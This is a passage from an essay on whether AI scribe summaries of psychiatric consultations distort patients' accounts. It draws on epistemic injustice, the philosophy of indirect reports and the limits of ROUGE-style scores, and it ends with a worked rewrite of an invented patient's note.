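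A patient's denial can be good evidence that they are well. Slack and Barclay describe a study of 63 people with schizophrenia and 27 others in which phone data predicted relapse with 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity, meaning that it caught 89% of relapses and raised a false alarm in 25% of cases without a relapse. If 100 out of 1,000 people were about to relapse (an invented figure), there would be 89 correct alarms and 225 false ones, so most people who insisted they were well after an alarm would be right.

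A summary can turn a denial into a symptom in the same way, by recording "I'm not depressed" as "limited insight." But the appeal to objective data does not carry over to summaries. Phone data is independent of the patient's words, whereas the history in a draft note is made from them. If the patient and the note disagree about what the patient said, the note, however official it looks, adds no evidence of its own.

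McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, worry that clinicians will rank an AI's output above the patient's account and their own judgement. In one of their invented cases, a patient shares a news story with the comment "brb, jumping off the balcony now". The patient's psychiatrist, alerted by an app that monitors the patient's posts, seeks a compulsory assessment even though the patient denies feeling suicidal. In another, a patient comes to an emergency department asking for help with suicidal thoughts. A model rates the patient's need as low because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the hospital refers them back to their outpatient team.

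The balcony case applies almost unchanged to summaries, because the problem comes from separating words from the tone in which someone used them. The emergency case applies less directly, because it depends on a prediction that determines who gets help. A summariser's output doesn't determine that unless it includes a draft assessment and plan that the clinician accepts.

McCradden and colleagues also point out that some errors are hard to see. If software explains a diagnosis of collapsed lung by highlighting the shoulder, a doctor will notice the mistake. If it explains a predicted suicide risk by a "history of suicidality", the doctor has no objective way to check whether that history matters now. Phrases such as "limited insight" are hard to check for a similar reason. McCradden and colleagues cite evidence that wrong AI advice can draw clinicians away from a first judgement that may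 have been right. A draft note might do this too, but only if the clinician reads it before signing.

### Sorting the distortions

A summary can therefore contribute to an injustice even though the summariser has no prejudices. Whether it does depends on the kind of distortion. The table applies the earlier checklist, whose criteria are a specific failure, an unfair cause and a loss to the patient as a knower.

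| Distortion | Condition met | Condition usually missing | Evidence that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The note misstates the patient's account | An unfair cause | Whether the error returns when the software processes the recording again |
| Systematic error that falls on everyone | The account regularly loses something that matters | A link to who the patient is | Whether professionals' statements suffer equally, and why the buyer chose the settings |
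| Error that follows identity | A link to who the patient is | Prejudice, and often a loss of credibility | A swap test, then a test of how readers respond |
| Loss of the patient's own concepts | The note replaces ideas the patient already had | Someone who could have used them and did not | Whether clinicians restore the patient's terms when they edit |
| Reconstrual before engagement | The wording changes before anyone explores it | An unsupported assumption about the patient's competence | What the clinician asked, and why they signed |

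If an AI scribe once drops the "don't" from "I don't want to die", it could do serious harm without anyone being prejudiced. If the patient then calls to correct the note, and the clinic assumes that a psychiatric patient must be confused about what they said, the clinic's response meets Fricker's definition of an injustice, although the original error does not.

A template with no room for the patient's explanation affects every patient. Fricker wrote mainly about groups such as women and Black people, and a fault that affects all patients is hard to describe as prejudice against any one of these groups. Bortolotti, however, applies the idea of agential injustice to patients as a group. If being a patient counts as an identity, the useful comparison is between patients and professionals. A summariser that loses patients' explanations but keeps clinicians' treats patients' explanations as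 less important, whereas one that loses as much from both groups is just bad at summarising. The role-exchange test could be adapted to detect this unequal treatment. The cause may still be innocent, such as a template built around billing.

Rickman's swap test linked Gemma's omissions to gender. But leaving out women's health conditions is different from doubting the women, and nobody has traced the omissions to prejudice in Gemma's training data. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* (2021) points out that doctors need reliable generalisations to make a diagnosis. A summary, however, has to report one woman's needs, so even an accurate generalisation about women wouldn't justify leaving out her health conditions.

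Prejudice could enter later, when an organisation decides whether to keep a tool. Suppose a council learns that its tool understates women's needs but keeps it because managers assume women cope better. The managers' prejudice would then be a cause of the distorted summaries, even though the software had not changed.

Slack and Barclay retell the experience of Holly, which is an example of how a patient's concepts can be lost. Holly told her psychiatrist about voices that she found positive and meaningful. The psychiatrist sent her for tests of her brain's electrical activity and told her she was hallucinating. An AI scribe in the room might have written "auditory hallucinations", matching the psychiatrist's interpretation. The psychiatrist would be responsible for the contributory injustice, for not taking up Holly's understanding of her voices, and the scribe would only have made it harder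 for later readers to notice.

A draft could also replace Holly's terms even when the psychiatrist was willing to use them. Pozzi uses "automated hermeneutical appropriation" for cases in which a system sets the meaning of shared terms without human oversight and doctors can do little to protect patients from the result. A scribe seldom meets the second condition, because the clinician can type the patient's words back in. One possible unfair cause is the exclusion of people with lived experience. Slack and Barclay cite a review of 132 studies of algorithms in mental health care, only four of which substantially involved such people. This is good evidence of exclusion, though the review was not about scribes.

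Bortolotti's test for injustice is whether the listener explored a report before discounting it. An AI summariser never explores a report, so its rewording alone can't show whether a note is unjust. The transcript is more useful because it shows what the psychiatrist asked. Suppose a patient reports exhaustion and the summary changes this to "low mood". If the psychiatrist asked several questions about the exhaustion and still suspected depression, the note is a poor record of a considered disagreement. The note is unjust by Bortolotti's test if nobody asked and the psychiatrist signed it because "low mood" seemed right for that sort of patient.

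### The running example

The running example doesn't state the patient's gender, race or age, so nothing in the draft can be traced to those. The only relevant identity is being a psychiatric patient. Researchers could test its effect by giving the summariser the same fifty words twice, once as part of a psychiatric appointment and once as part of a family doctor visit. They would have to use the same template both times, since a heading for insight might itself prompt a comment on it. If "limited insight" appeared only in the psychiatric version, the identity would have made the difference.

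The phrases in the draft belong to different rows of the table. "Non-compliant" is probably a systematic error that affects everyone, since clinicians use the word for all kinds of patients. The omission of the remark about the last doctor could be a random error. "Low mood" is a reconstrual. "Limited insight" is the most likely to be an injustice because it lowers the patient's credibility.

Whether the patient is wronged also depends on what the psychiatrist does with the draft. If the psychiatrist deletes "limited insight", the patient has lost nothing. If the psychiatrist carelessly signs without reading, the harm depends on what later readers do. But if the psychiatrist reads the phrase and keeps it, thinking that psychiatric patients always have some excuse for how they feel, the psychiatrist is discounting what this patient said because of a belief about a group, without asking whether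 caring for Mum could explain the exhaustion. That would be testimonial injustice, with the psychiatrist as the hearer.

### A patient whose report is delusional

It is harder to judge a note about something that is almost certainly false. In another invented case, a woman tells her psychiatrist:

> "The neighbours pump gas through my wall to get me out. I wake up with a headache every morning, and it goes when I leave the flat."

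The patient accused her last two sets of neighbours of the same thing, and she hears her current neighbours discussing her through a radio that is switched off. The draft reads, "Persecutory delusions about neighbours. Limited insight."

Calling the patient's belief about the neighbours delusional does her no injustice. The psychiatrist has grounds for doing so beyond a diagnosis, so the patient did not deserve to be believed more on that point.

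On the headache, though, the woman deserved more attention than the draft gave her. A headache that clears up away from home can be a sign of carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler, so a doctor should ask about it whoever reports it. She is well placed to know when her head hurts, even if she is wrong about the cause.

Whether the omission is an injustice depends on why it happened. The summariser may drop headaches from many psychiatric notes, which would be a systematic error. Researchers could test whether the delusion caused the omission by removing the sentence about the neighbours and running the summariser again. If the headache then appeared in the note, the software would have reproduced what Saks's doctor did when he blamed her headache on psychosis. A psychiatrist who saw the headache in a draft and cut it as part of the delusion would meet more of the conditions for an injustice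 than the software could.

### When a scribe makes a note fairer

A scribe's note may also be fairer than the one a hurried clinician would have written. Fatigue doesn't affect the software towards the end of a clinic, and a patient's rudeness at the last visit can't influence the new note unless someone gives the software the old notes. Ursin and Salloch add that a clinician who isn't typing has more attention for the patient's story. This could help prevent injustices during the conversation, such as cutting the patient short.

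The most relevant evidence comes from *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, which examined notes from 20,302 annual check-ups. A preprint of the study, *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care*, describes four matched groups of visits from two Boston hospital systems: those with an AI scribe, those with a human scribe, those in the same period with neither, and those from before scribes were introduced. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports that the AI-scribed group contained 5,076 notes. GPT-4o estimated symptom levels in each note across six broad areas of mental functioning, and the AI-scribed notes scored higher than those of the other groups in all six.

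This suggests that scribes record distress that clinicians' notes leave out. But a note could list more symptoms and still omit why the patient thinks they have them. GPT-4o may also have found symptoms more easily in text written by another language model. Every patient had also completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, so comparing each note with the patient's own answers would be a better test of fairness than the level of symptoms in the note.

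Doctors were nevertheless less likely to diagnose depression or intervene after visits with an AI scribe, and a patient gains little from a complete record of their distress if the doctor ignores it.

Scribes could also supply evidence that this field lacks. Nielsen and colleagues object that researchers often assume prejudice without knowing why a clinician discounted a patient's statement. A clinic that kept its transcripts, drafts and final notes could check whether clinicians cut or cast doubt on some patients' statements more often than others', even when the drafts had reported them plainly. Kay and colleagues outline a similar search for large collections of text. Members of an affected group would first identify the stories that discredit them, software would look for these stories, and the group would judge the results. A search like this in clinical records could measure how clinicians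 treat what patients say, although it would not prove the clinicians' motives.

A recording can also help an individual patient. Slack and Barclay suggest that device data could support a patient who says a drug isn't working. In the running example, a recording of the earlier appointment could show that the patient did tell the last doctor about the tablets. But McCradden and colleagues insist that "patient testimonies should not require validation by an AI system". If clinics get used to checking complaints against recordings, they may start to doubt patients whose complaints were never recorded, including those who asked for the scribe to be switched off.

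## What a faithful summary of someone's account requires

A recording can show what a patient said, but people can still disagree about whether a note is faithful to it. The draft note in the running example uses none of the words in the patient's account, but it could still be faithful, because people often report one another in different words. Philosophers of language have spent decades working out when such a report is correct.

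### Saying the same thing in other words

Davidson (1968), in *On Saying That*, asked what makes "Galileo said that the earth moves" true when Galileo used Italian words. He splits the sentence into an announcement, "Galileo said that", and the reporter's own utterance, "The earth moves", which the word "that" points to. The report is true if this utterance and one of Galileo's make the two speakers "samesayers". The reporter can use any words that have the same import now as Galileo's had then, and does not have to believe that the earth moves.

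Davidson's idea gives a quick test for the history section of a note, which mostly reports what the patient said but omits the words "the patient said that". A reader can put those words back in front of each phrase and check whether the sentence is true. "The patient said that they had caregiver stress" is stiff but fair. "The patient said that they had low mood" is doubtful, and "The patient said that they had limited insight" is plainly false.

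Samesaying can't require exactly the same meaning, because then no summary could pass. Cappelen and Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, show that ordinary reports are much looser. If a man says he bought some shoes and then ate lunch, a report that he said he bought some shoes is true. A journalist can sum up a long speech on economic policy as "Clinton says he'll cut taxes", even if Clinton never used those words. If a professor says "I didn't fail any students", a colleague can report that he said Alice passed.

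A report can also preserve the meaning of what someone said and still misrepresent them. Suppose Benson explains that a fortnight is two weeks. "Benson said that two weeks are two weeks" has the same meaning, on the usual view of synonyms, but misrepresents what he was telling people. Even repeating the same words can mislead. If a listener sarcastically says that a dreadful lecture was really good, a reporter who repeats this without the sarcasm gets it wrong. An AI scribe that works only from a transcript could easily make the same mistake.

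Cappelen and Lepore conclude that nobody can say in advance which features of an utterance a report must preserve, because that depends on the speaker, the audience and what each of them knows. Wieland, in *Indirect Reports and Pragmatics*, agrees that context matters but thinks reporters still follow systematic constraints, mainly about relevance. In one of Wieland's examples, a woman says she had low-fat nachos for lunch. "She said she had nachos" is normally a fair report, but it misleads a listener who has just asked whether she ate anything healthy.

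"Stopped the tablets in March" is a faithful summary for a pharmacist who only needs to know what the patient is taking, but it misleads a doctor choosing the next drug because it leaves out the possible side effect. In conversation, people usually know who is listening and why. A clinical note has many readers, some of whom will open it years later with questions its writer did not foresee. The note therefore has to meet a stricter standard than ordinary speech and remain accurate for the decisions its readers are likely to base on it.

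### The patient's terms and the reporter's terms

Philosophers distinguish between reporting a belief in the believer's terms (*de dicto*) and in the reporter's own (*de re*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* explains this with a story from W. V. Quine. Ralph sees a man in a trench coat sneaking around at night and thinks he is a spy. The man is Ortcutt, whom Ralph also knows as the respectable mayor. "Ralph believes that the mayor is a spy" seems false, because Ralph would reject it. But in another sense Ralph does believe this of the mayor, because the man he suspects is the mayor.

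According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, people extract information from someone else's belief by reporting it in their own terms, which puts it in a form they can use in their own reasoning. For example, a prescriber who restates a patient's "watching my life on telly" as "depersonalisation" might then find it in a list of side effects.

A reporter who changes the terms assumes that the old and new ones refer to the same thing, as "Ortcutt" and "the mayor" do. The table shows what the reporter would be assuming about the patient in the running example.

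| Patient's words | Reporter's terms | What the reporter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "the tablets" | The drug's name and dose | The record shows which tablets the patient means |
| "worn out from looking after Mum" | Caregiver stress | Very little |
| "watching my life on telly" | Depersonalisation | The experience was of this kind |
| "I'm not depressed" | Limited insight | The patient is depressed |

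The first two changes are safe. The third is a reasonable guess, and the clinician should label it as a guess. The fourth assumes what the patient disputes.

Even when two terms refer to the same thing, replacing the speaker's term with the other can misreport what they said. The earth is the third planet from the sun, but the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) treats it as a mistake to infer from "Galileo said that the earth moves" that Galileo said the third planet from the sun moves. Cappelen and Lepore would accept some substitutions like this in the right context. A clinical note can avoid the problem by giving the patient's phrase and the clinician's term separately.

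### Keeping reasons as well as actions

A faithful summary should keep a person's reason for an action with the action, because the reason changes how readers judge it. Unconnected actions can be separated. If a man bought shoes and ate lunch, a report can leave out one without changing the other.

Keeping every reason is impractical, because a patient can spend ten minutes explaining one decision. A more practical rule is to keep a reason if readers would otherwise assume a different one, or would act differently without it. This rule would keep the reason for stopping the tablets, which meets both conditions, but usually not the reason for moving an appointment from Tuesday to Thursday.

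The obvious objection to keeping the patient's version is its length. It takes seventeen words, from "stopped" to "telly", while "non-compliant with medication" takes three. Some of the Devon clinicians interviewed for *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* suggested putting personal information under existing tabs in the electronic record, or marking important points with an icon. Better layout would let a hurried reader skip the detail without anyone deleting it.

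Including people's reasons in a summary takes space. In the life-story study, Llama-3.1-8B's summary of the woman who turned down her first job includes her administrative work but not why she chose it. The human-written summary that Subbiah and colleagues print beside it explains that she chose it because of her family's money troubles and her brothers' illnesses. That summary is also much longer, which partly accounts for the difference.

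### Keeping the patient's own words

A summary cannot keep all of a patient's wording, so it should give priority to words the patient repeats, prefers to an alternative or bases an explanation on. "Worn out" is worth keeping because the patient contrasts it with "depressed". Replacing "telly" with "television" would lose little. In the life-story example, the human writer kept the woman's titles for the chapters of her life, such as "Finding Myself", but the model did not.

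Keeping such a phrase beside the clinical term also lets a reader check whether the term fits.

One objection is that quotation marks can look like a sneer, as they did around "chronic bronchitis". Linguists usually distinguish between mixed quotation, which attributes words to a speaker, and scare quotes, which distance the writer from a word. "Alice said that life 'is difficult to understand'" seems to be the first kind, and "Several 'groupies' followed the band" the second. De Brabanter (2005) argues in *On an alleged distinction between Mixed Quotation and Scare Quoting* that no principled boundary separates them. If the sentence about Alice continued "to use Rupert's favourite expression", the quoted words would be Rupert's. Readers work out what the marks mean from the context.

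How a reader interprets quotation marks in a psychiatric note depends partly on what they already think of psychiatric patients, so no punctuation rule can guarantee a fair reading, but some habits should help. De Brabanter observes that the usual examples of scare quotes are short, which suggests that quoting a whole clause is safer than quoting a single word. "Patient reports 'exhaustion'" sounds sceptical, while "The patient said, 'I'm worn out from looking after Mum'" does not. Clinicians can also quote statements they believe, so that quotation marks do not become a sign of doubt, or leave out the marks and write that the patient says they are worn out.

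### Keeping the strength of the claim

Wieland points out that reporters can mislead by adding a detail as well as by dropping one. If a man says he met a woman at a party, it is usually wrong to report that he said he met a beautiful woman. In a psychiatric note, the risky details are often about frequency or certainty. The patient in the example has the thoughts on "some nights" and would "never" act on them. The draft leaves out "some nights" and reduces "never" to "denies intent".

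Reporters can also turn a hint into a statement. A woman who remarks that a room is stuffy may well want somebody to open the window, but she could reasonably object to a report that she said so. The professor has less reason to object to the report about Alice, because what he said and the fact that she was his student together imply that she passed. The patient's remark that everyone would sleep better "if I wasn't here" is more like the remark about the stuffy room. It probably expresses a thought about being dead, but the words don't imply that. "The patient said they think about being dead" would be an unfaithful report, while "passive suicidal ideation" is a sound clinical inference if the note presents it as one.

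Some clinicians will worry that recording the patient's "never" without softening it is dangerous, because it might reassure a colleague too much. The summary should therefore record separately how sure the patient sounded and how much risk the clinician sees, which may be higher. If there is room for only one, it should be the clinician's judgement, because missing a suicide risk could lead to a death.

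The clinician should also record what they asked. Roth and Ayers warn that a psychiatrist might assess suicide risk thoroughly but sign an AI draft that leaves the assessment out. If the patient later died by suicide, the psychiatrist could be held liable despite good care, because the note would not show it.

### Attributing interpretations

Patients interpret their experience too. "Worn out from looking after Mum" is a claim about what caused the exhaustion, and the patient could be wrong. A note can include such claims, but it should identify the source of every interpretation. "Low mood" fails this requirement because a reader cannot tell whether it came from the patient, the psychiatrist or the software.

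Delusions are a good test of this rule. In the earlier invented case, a woman told her psychiatrist that the neighbours were pumping gas through her wall. On Davidson's account, reporting this in her terms does not lend it support, because a report of what someone said can be true when what they said is false. The note can record that she says the neighbours pump gas into her flat, and then that the psychiatrist considers this a persecutory delusion because she accused two previous sets of neighbours of the same thing.

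Davidson also discusses how to tell a strange belief from a strange use of words. In his example, a man says there is a hippopotamus in his refrigerator. When questioned, he adds that it is roundish and wrinkled, and that he squeezes two or three for breakfast, which makes it clear that he means an orange. Davidson advises choosing the interpretation that makes the speaker agree with us as much as possible, though he thinks that beyond a certain point nothing can settle whether the belief or the vocabulary is odd.

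Psychiatrists can't follow that advice completely, or they would explain away every delusion as an unusual use of words. But they can ask the questions that revealed the orange. If the woman says that the "gas" smells of burning and comes when the heating is on, part of her account may describe a faulty boiler. A later reader can reconsider both explanations if the note keeps her words and her answers, but not if it records only "persecutory delusions about neighbours".

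A long delusional account still needs shortening. The summary should keep the central belief, the grounds the patient gives for it, and anything that would matter even if the belief were false. In this case, that includes the headaches that go away when she leaves the flat.

### Leaving disagreements visible

A note can attribute every opinion correctly and still hide a disagreement. If the patient's view appears near the top and the psychiatrist's diagnosis near the bottom, a colleague who reads only the diagnosis may assume that the patient accepts it. The note should therefore state the disagreement beside the conclusion it concerns. In the role-exchange test described earlier, such a note would count as giving both versions.

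The note should include disagreements between the doctor and patient about the diagnosis, the treatment or what the patient intends to do. It can usually leave out minor ones, such as whether the last appointment was on a Tuesday.

Patients also change their answers during an appointment, sometimes under pressure. In Bortolotti's recordings, for example, Robert's "not tonight" was a reply to the practitioner's suggestion. A summary that kept only that answer would sound more reassuring than the conversation was. A faithful summary should also record that he said he was suicidal and include the question that led to his answer.

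### Letting the patient check

Cappelen and Lepore mention that a listener may ask after a talk, "So, what you are saying is that…?", and that sometimes the right answer is "yes, exactly." A psychiatrist can check their understanding in the same way by reading the history back before the patient leaves. The patient is normally the best judge of whether the history reports what they meant. The patient should also see the assessment, but the psychiatrist does not need their approval for a professional opinion.

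A patient's agreement with a summary is useful evidence that it is faithful, but not proof, because someone who is tired or frightened may agree to almost anything. A patient might ask the psychiatrist to delete a suicidal remark that the patient did make. It is safer to keep the remark and add what the patient now says about it. Someone too unwell to check the note that day should have another chance.

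A note is much easier to check while the recording still exists. Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a limited period in which people can check the note against the recording or transcript, which the system then deletes by default. They would keep this material only if the patient had given informed consent, and would restrict its use for other purposes, such as developing commercial products.

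Stored recordings of intimate conversations are a target for hackers, and data protection law favours keeping as little data as possible. A transcript that differs from the final note could also be used in a lawsuit. Keeping recordings only briefly reduces these risks, but it leaves less time for a patient who first reads the note months later to check it against the recording. Clinics that delete recordings as soon as the professional has checked the note give patients no time to do so.

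The results reported so far for shared summaries are encouraging, but they don't show whether a patient's corrections make the clinical record more faithful, or whether they would do so in psychiatry. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework* cites work in rheumatology in which patients helped write summaries of their consultations, which supported continuity of care and improved health literacy. It also describes reports based on questionnaires about patients' values, which brought care plans closer to patients' preferences and made decisions easier for them. Summaries given to patients after appointments have improved their awareness and their use of medication, though many are hard to read.

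### What automatic scores miss

The simplest version of ROUGE, which counts shared words, can be worked out by hand. Suppose the reference summary is:

> The patient stopped the tablets in March because they made life feel like television.

A summariser could produce either of these sentences:

A faithful summary preserves what the person said happened and why, without adding judgment or doubt. An example is "They came off their medication in March because it felt like watching themselves on TV." Changing this to "The patient refused the tablets in March and claims they made life feel like television" distorts the account. "Refused" can suggest defiance, "claims" can suggest disbelief, and the new wording loses the person's description of watching themselves.

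The reference has 14 words and each of the others has 15. The faithful sentence shares five words with the reference ("they", "in", "March", "because" and "like"). The distorting one shares twelve, all except "refused", "and" and "claims". Precision is the number of shared words divided by the length of the new sentence, and recall is the same number divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score combines the two:

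> F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the new sentence + words in the reference)

| Sentence | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Distorting | 12 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The sentence that expresses blame and doubt about the patient scores more than twice as high as the faithful one. The gap is wider with ROUGE-L, the version used in the cardiology study. ROUGE-L takes word order into account, so the faithful sentence no longer gets credit for "they" and its score falls to 0.28, while the other sentence stays at 0.83.

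When developers average these scores over many summaries, an unlucky paraphrase matters little, but averaging does not help with reframing, which often depends on a few words. A 200-word note that matched its reference except for three substituted words would still score 0.985.

The choice of formula also matters. Subbiah and colleagues compared each summary with what the interviewee had said, not with a reference summary, so they used precision, which does not penalise a summary for being much shorter than its source. But it also does not penalise omissions. A summary of the running example containing only "I stopped the tablets in March" would have perfect precision, because the patient said every word. The actual draft would score zero, but a fair note written entirely in clinical terms would too.

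Scores that compare meaning, such as BERTScore, should do better with the faithful sentence because they can match "medication" with "tablets" and "TV" with "television". They can also detect differences that word counts miss, as BERTScore did between groups of interviewees in the life-story study. But "refused" is fairly close in meaning to "stopped", so the added blame may barely change the score.

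The two kinds of score can rank different models first. When the models in the cardiology study were given no examples to follow, Mistral-8B scored highest on ROUGE-L and Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on BERTScore.

An entailment check tests whether one text follows from another. Checking whether each statement in the note follows from the transcript should flag "limited insight" as unsupported. The reverse check, whether each thing the patient said follows from the note, should show that the last doctor is missing. Together, the two checks are more informative than a single similarity score.

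Checking that each statement in a summary follows from the patient's account would still miss some reframing. "Non-compliant with medication" arguably follows from the fact that the patient stopped taking the tablets, and "claims" is literally true of anyone who asserts something. Benson's fortnight example shows that two statements can follow from each other and still tell a listener different things. Someone therefore has to read the note and consider how it makes the patient sound.

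### Provenance labels

Readers can judge a statement more fairly if they know where it came from. Roth and Ayers ask developers to label every field in a note as transcribed or inferred by the software, and to record the basis for each inference. "Low mood", for example, might carry the label "inferred from the patient's remarks about exhaustion and nights". A psychiatrist who saw that label would know to check the inference rather than search the transcript for the words "low mood".

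They also want developers to let clinicians switch the history, observations and assessment on or off separately, and to make it easy for clinicians to add their own observations. Developers could reserve some sections, particularly the assessment, for the clinician.

A label such as "said by the patient" is fairly easy to verify by searching the transcript for the words, but the basis for an inference is harder to check. Some products may already let clinicians ask about the draft, but Roth and Ayers point out that the answer is also generated text and deserves no more trust than the draft. If a psychiatrist asks why the draft reads "limited insight", the tool may produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with how it wrote the phrase. A link to the relevant lines of the transcript would be more useful than an explanation.

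Labels should also help with what Ursin and Salloch call "hallucinated compliance", in which a scribe fills in a standard section about something that nobody discussed or did. A sentence such as "risks and benefits discussed" would then have no transcript lines to link to.

But labels cannot show what a summary left out, and a page full of them might be tiring to read. Roth and Ayers describe their recommendations as clinical reasoning, not validated guidelines, so the effect on readers is still unknown.

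### The example rewritten

The table below is one way to rewrite the note for the invented patient. It assumes the psychiatrist suspects depression and forgot to ask what "if I wasn't here" meant. It has no mental status examination because the example doesn't describe how the patient looked or behaved.

| Note | Source |
|---|---|
| "Some nights I think everyone would sleep better if I wasn't here, but I'd never do anything." | Patient, unprompted |
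| Passive suicidal ideation. | Inferred by the scribe from the line above, confirmed by the psychiatrist |
| I did not ask what "if I wasn't here" meant. Will ring today. | Psychiatrist |
| Stopped the tablets in March because they "made me feel I was watching my life on telly". | Patient |
| Told the last doctor. | Patient |
| Possible depersonalisation, perhaps a side effect; check the earlier notes. | Psychiatrist, inferred from the two lines above |
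| Worn out from looking after their mother, not depressed. | Patient |
| I suspect depression, because of the thoughts at night. The patient disagrees. | Psychiatrist |

The psychiatrist puts the suicidal thoughts first because a colleague on the night shift may read no further. They quote the patient's sentence in full, which keeps both "some nights" and "never", and then give the clinical term so that nobody mistakes the remark for ordinary tiredness. They also admit which question they haven't asked yet and say when they will ask it, because a reader would otherwise assume that the term establishes what the patient meant.

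The summary now gives the date and reason instead of "non-compliant". It quotes a whole clause after "because", which presents the clause as the patient's reason without casting doubt on it. It marks "depersonalisation" as only a possibility because the psychiatrist has just one sentence to go on. The remark about the last doctor gives the psychiatrist somewhere to look for more information.

The source column also makes most reporting verbs unnecessary. A note would normally add "says" or "reports" to "told the last doctor" to show that the clinician has only the patient's word for it. Here the label already shows that, so the note doesn't need "claims" or "apparently".

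The note puts the patient's view that they are not depressed directly above the psychiatrist's suspicion that they are. It gives a reason for each, and the patient could answer the psychiatrist's. The note no longer includes "low mood", because nobody reported or observed it. "Limited insight" was also removed, since the only evidence for it was the disagreement, which the note now states openly. The psychiatrist could read the patient's four lines back during the phone call and add any corrections.

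Leaving aside the source column, the note has 85 words, which makes it longer than the account it summarises. Nearly half of them are the psychiatrist's own contribution, and a real appointment would give a summariser far more to condense. A busy colleague could still want something shorter, so the full note might have a line like this at the top:

> Passive suicidal ideation, says would never act. Stopped tablets (side effect?). Worn-out carer, disputes depression.

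That is fifteen words, one more than the original draft. It leaves out the date, the last doctor and the television, so it needs the full note underneath.
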